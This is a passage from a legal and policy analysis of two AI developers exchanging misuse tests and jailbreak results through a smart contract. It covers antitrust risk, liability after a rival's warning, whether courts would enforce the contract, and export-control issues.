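Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill because they think fear of antitrust law could deter legitimate cooperation. The bill might cover a warning that a foreign group was distilling both companies' models, but it seems unlikely to cover a routine swap of misuse scores, which involves no foreign adversary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies share cyber threat information without antitrust liability, and some of Alpha's transcripts might qualify. But ArcaMax reports that a long-term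 renewal of that law has been held up.

A broad exemption looks much less likely. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

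The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

Such a letter is probably Alpha and Beta's best option. They could request one before they trade anything, describing the 500 questions, the transcripts and the access. But a favourable letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement decisions.

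### The contract as evidence

A smart contract leaves an unusually exact record. Alpha and Beta could show a court the hashes of the tests and conditions, the dates, and the file that each received. If a plaintiff alleged that they had swapped prices, they could open the files to show that these contained only misuse scores. In PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, a lawyer advises companies to define a collaboration's purpose at the start and to tie each restriction to it. Alpha and Beta could follow this advice almost line by line in the conditions for a trade.

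The same record would prove that the two companies had an agreement, which every Section 1 case requires. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause effective, such as commitment, verification and consequences for defecting, also establish an anticompetitive agreement and its terms. A smart contract contains all of them, and a large deposit would look like a punishment for leaving a cartel.

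In a narrow trade, the smart contract's use as proof of an agreement matters less, because Alpha and Beta would sign a written agreement anyway. The dispute would be about what the agreement restrained. A smart contract that only exchanged jailbreaks and scores would help their defense, but one that also controlled launches would hurt it badly, since the plaintiff could read the restriction straight from the code. The record also would not include what Alpha's and Beta's engineers discussed by phone.

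The lawyer quoted by PYMNTS warned about restrictions that were defensible at first and "became stale over time", and recommended regular reviews. A contract that runs automatically, with code nobody can change, will go on enforcing a stale restriction. Alpha and Beta should write a new contract for each trade, or include a point at which either company's lawyers can stop the trade. That point has to come before the committee releases any key, or Beta could read Alpha's score and then raise a legal objection to avoid giving its own.

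### A rival's warning and later lawsuits

Suppose Beta tests Alpha's model and reports that it gives working instructions for breaking into a bank. Alpha launches the model unchanged, and a month later criminals use those instructions. In a negligence case, the victims would have to show that Alpha failed to take reasonable care. Beta's report would make this much easier, because Alpha could no longer say that it didn't know. A message from a competitor generally isn't confidential, though Alpha's discussions with its own lawyers might be.

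Musk made this point about his own proposal. Ehsan goes further and argues that voluntary cross-testing may be unstable, because the first company to adopt it gets the paper trail that companies staying out avoid.

Whether the warning hurts Alpha depends on what Alpha can do about it. Suppose the attack would cause $500 million of damage, and a court that held Alpha liable would make it pay the full amount.

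| | Chance of the attack | Chance that Alpha is liable for it | Alpha's expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2% | 30% | $3 million |
| Warning, launch unchanged | 2% | 80% | $8 million |
| Warning, problem fixed | 0.5% | 30% | $0.75 million |

If the fix costs $1 million, Alpha pays $1.75 million in total and is better off for having heard the warning. If the fix costs $6 million, Alpha will still make it, because $6.75 million is less than $8 million, but it would have expected to pay only $3 million if Beta had said nothing. Alpha therefore has a financial reason to avoid learning that it needs a $6 million fix, even though the fix would reduce the victims' expected losses by $7.5 million, from $10 million to $2.5 million.

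The objection is right about some warnings, mainly those that are expensive to act on. But ignorance isn't a complete defence, since a court can also ask what a careful developer would have found out. If most large developers swapped misuse tests before launch, refusing to take part could look careless. The calculation also includes only damages, and a developer whose model was used to rob a bank would lose customers too.

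Beta could misuse the process by sending Alpha 200 exaggerated warnings to try to slow the launch or fill Alpha's files with evidence. The agreement should require each warning to include a transcript and settings that let Alpha reproduce the problem. Alpha should then record its response to each one, because a note explaining that a supposed bank attack doesn't work would be useful evidence for Alpha later.

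A legal duty on every developer would remove the advantage of staying out, as Ehsan argues. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July that would create a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A legal duty would also help with antitrust, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. Felstead makes this argument about a mandatory pause, and it should apply at least as well to mandatory testing.

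Ehsan warns that compulsory cross-testing would raise the cost of launching a model, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones, and that two dominant developers could keep others out of the market by certifying each other. The law could instead require independent testers. That would avoid some of these problems, although Beta might then never see the attacks that worked on Alpha's model.

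### Whether courts would enforce the contract

A smart contract carries out its own terms, so courts matter mainly when a party wants to undo the result or claim something the code can't deliver. Courts generally apply ordinary contract law in these disputes. Under the US federal E-Sign Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract just because software helped to form it. The Law Commission of England and Wales concluded in 2021 that existing law could accommodate smart contracts.

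In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and B2C2, which had profited from them, sued. The Court of Appeal held that the exchange had broken its contract by reversing them. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer had known when writing the program. If a bug made Alpha's conditions accept an empty file from Beta, Alpha might similarly find it hard to cancel the trade.

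Alpha and Beta should therefore also sign an ordinary agreement. It should state whether the code or the text prevails if they conflict, which court hears disputes, and what each party may do with the goods afterwards. The ban on distillation can only go in this agreement, because code on a blockchain cannot detect a breach.

The deposits could also cause trouble in court. American courts enforce an agreed sum for breach if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. A deposit large enough to deter fraud that Alpha would rarely catch may be several times Alpha's actual loss. The smart contract would pay out anyway, but Beta could sue to get the money back. Alpha and Beta could reduce this risk by recording how they estimated their losses.

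Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has required smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a way to stop or interrupt execution. The European Commission proposed dropping the Act's rules for such contracts two months later, but a stop mechanism is sensible anyway.

US export controls can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Most safety scores wouldn't count as controlled information, but a transcript in which Alpha's model explains how to make a nerve agent might. Information that is already public is generally exempt, but Alpha's transcripts are secret.

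These rules don't fit the encrypted swap well. If Beta is in Toronto, sending it a strongly encrypted file generally isn't an export, but giving it the key can be. The committee members who release their shares of the key on 3 March might then be exporters. If Beta is in Shanghai, the exception for encrypted files doesn't apply when the files are stored in China, so Alpha might need a licence before it sends even the encrypted file.
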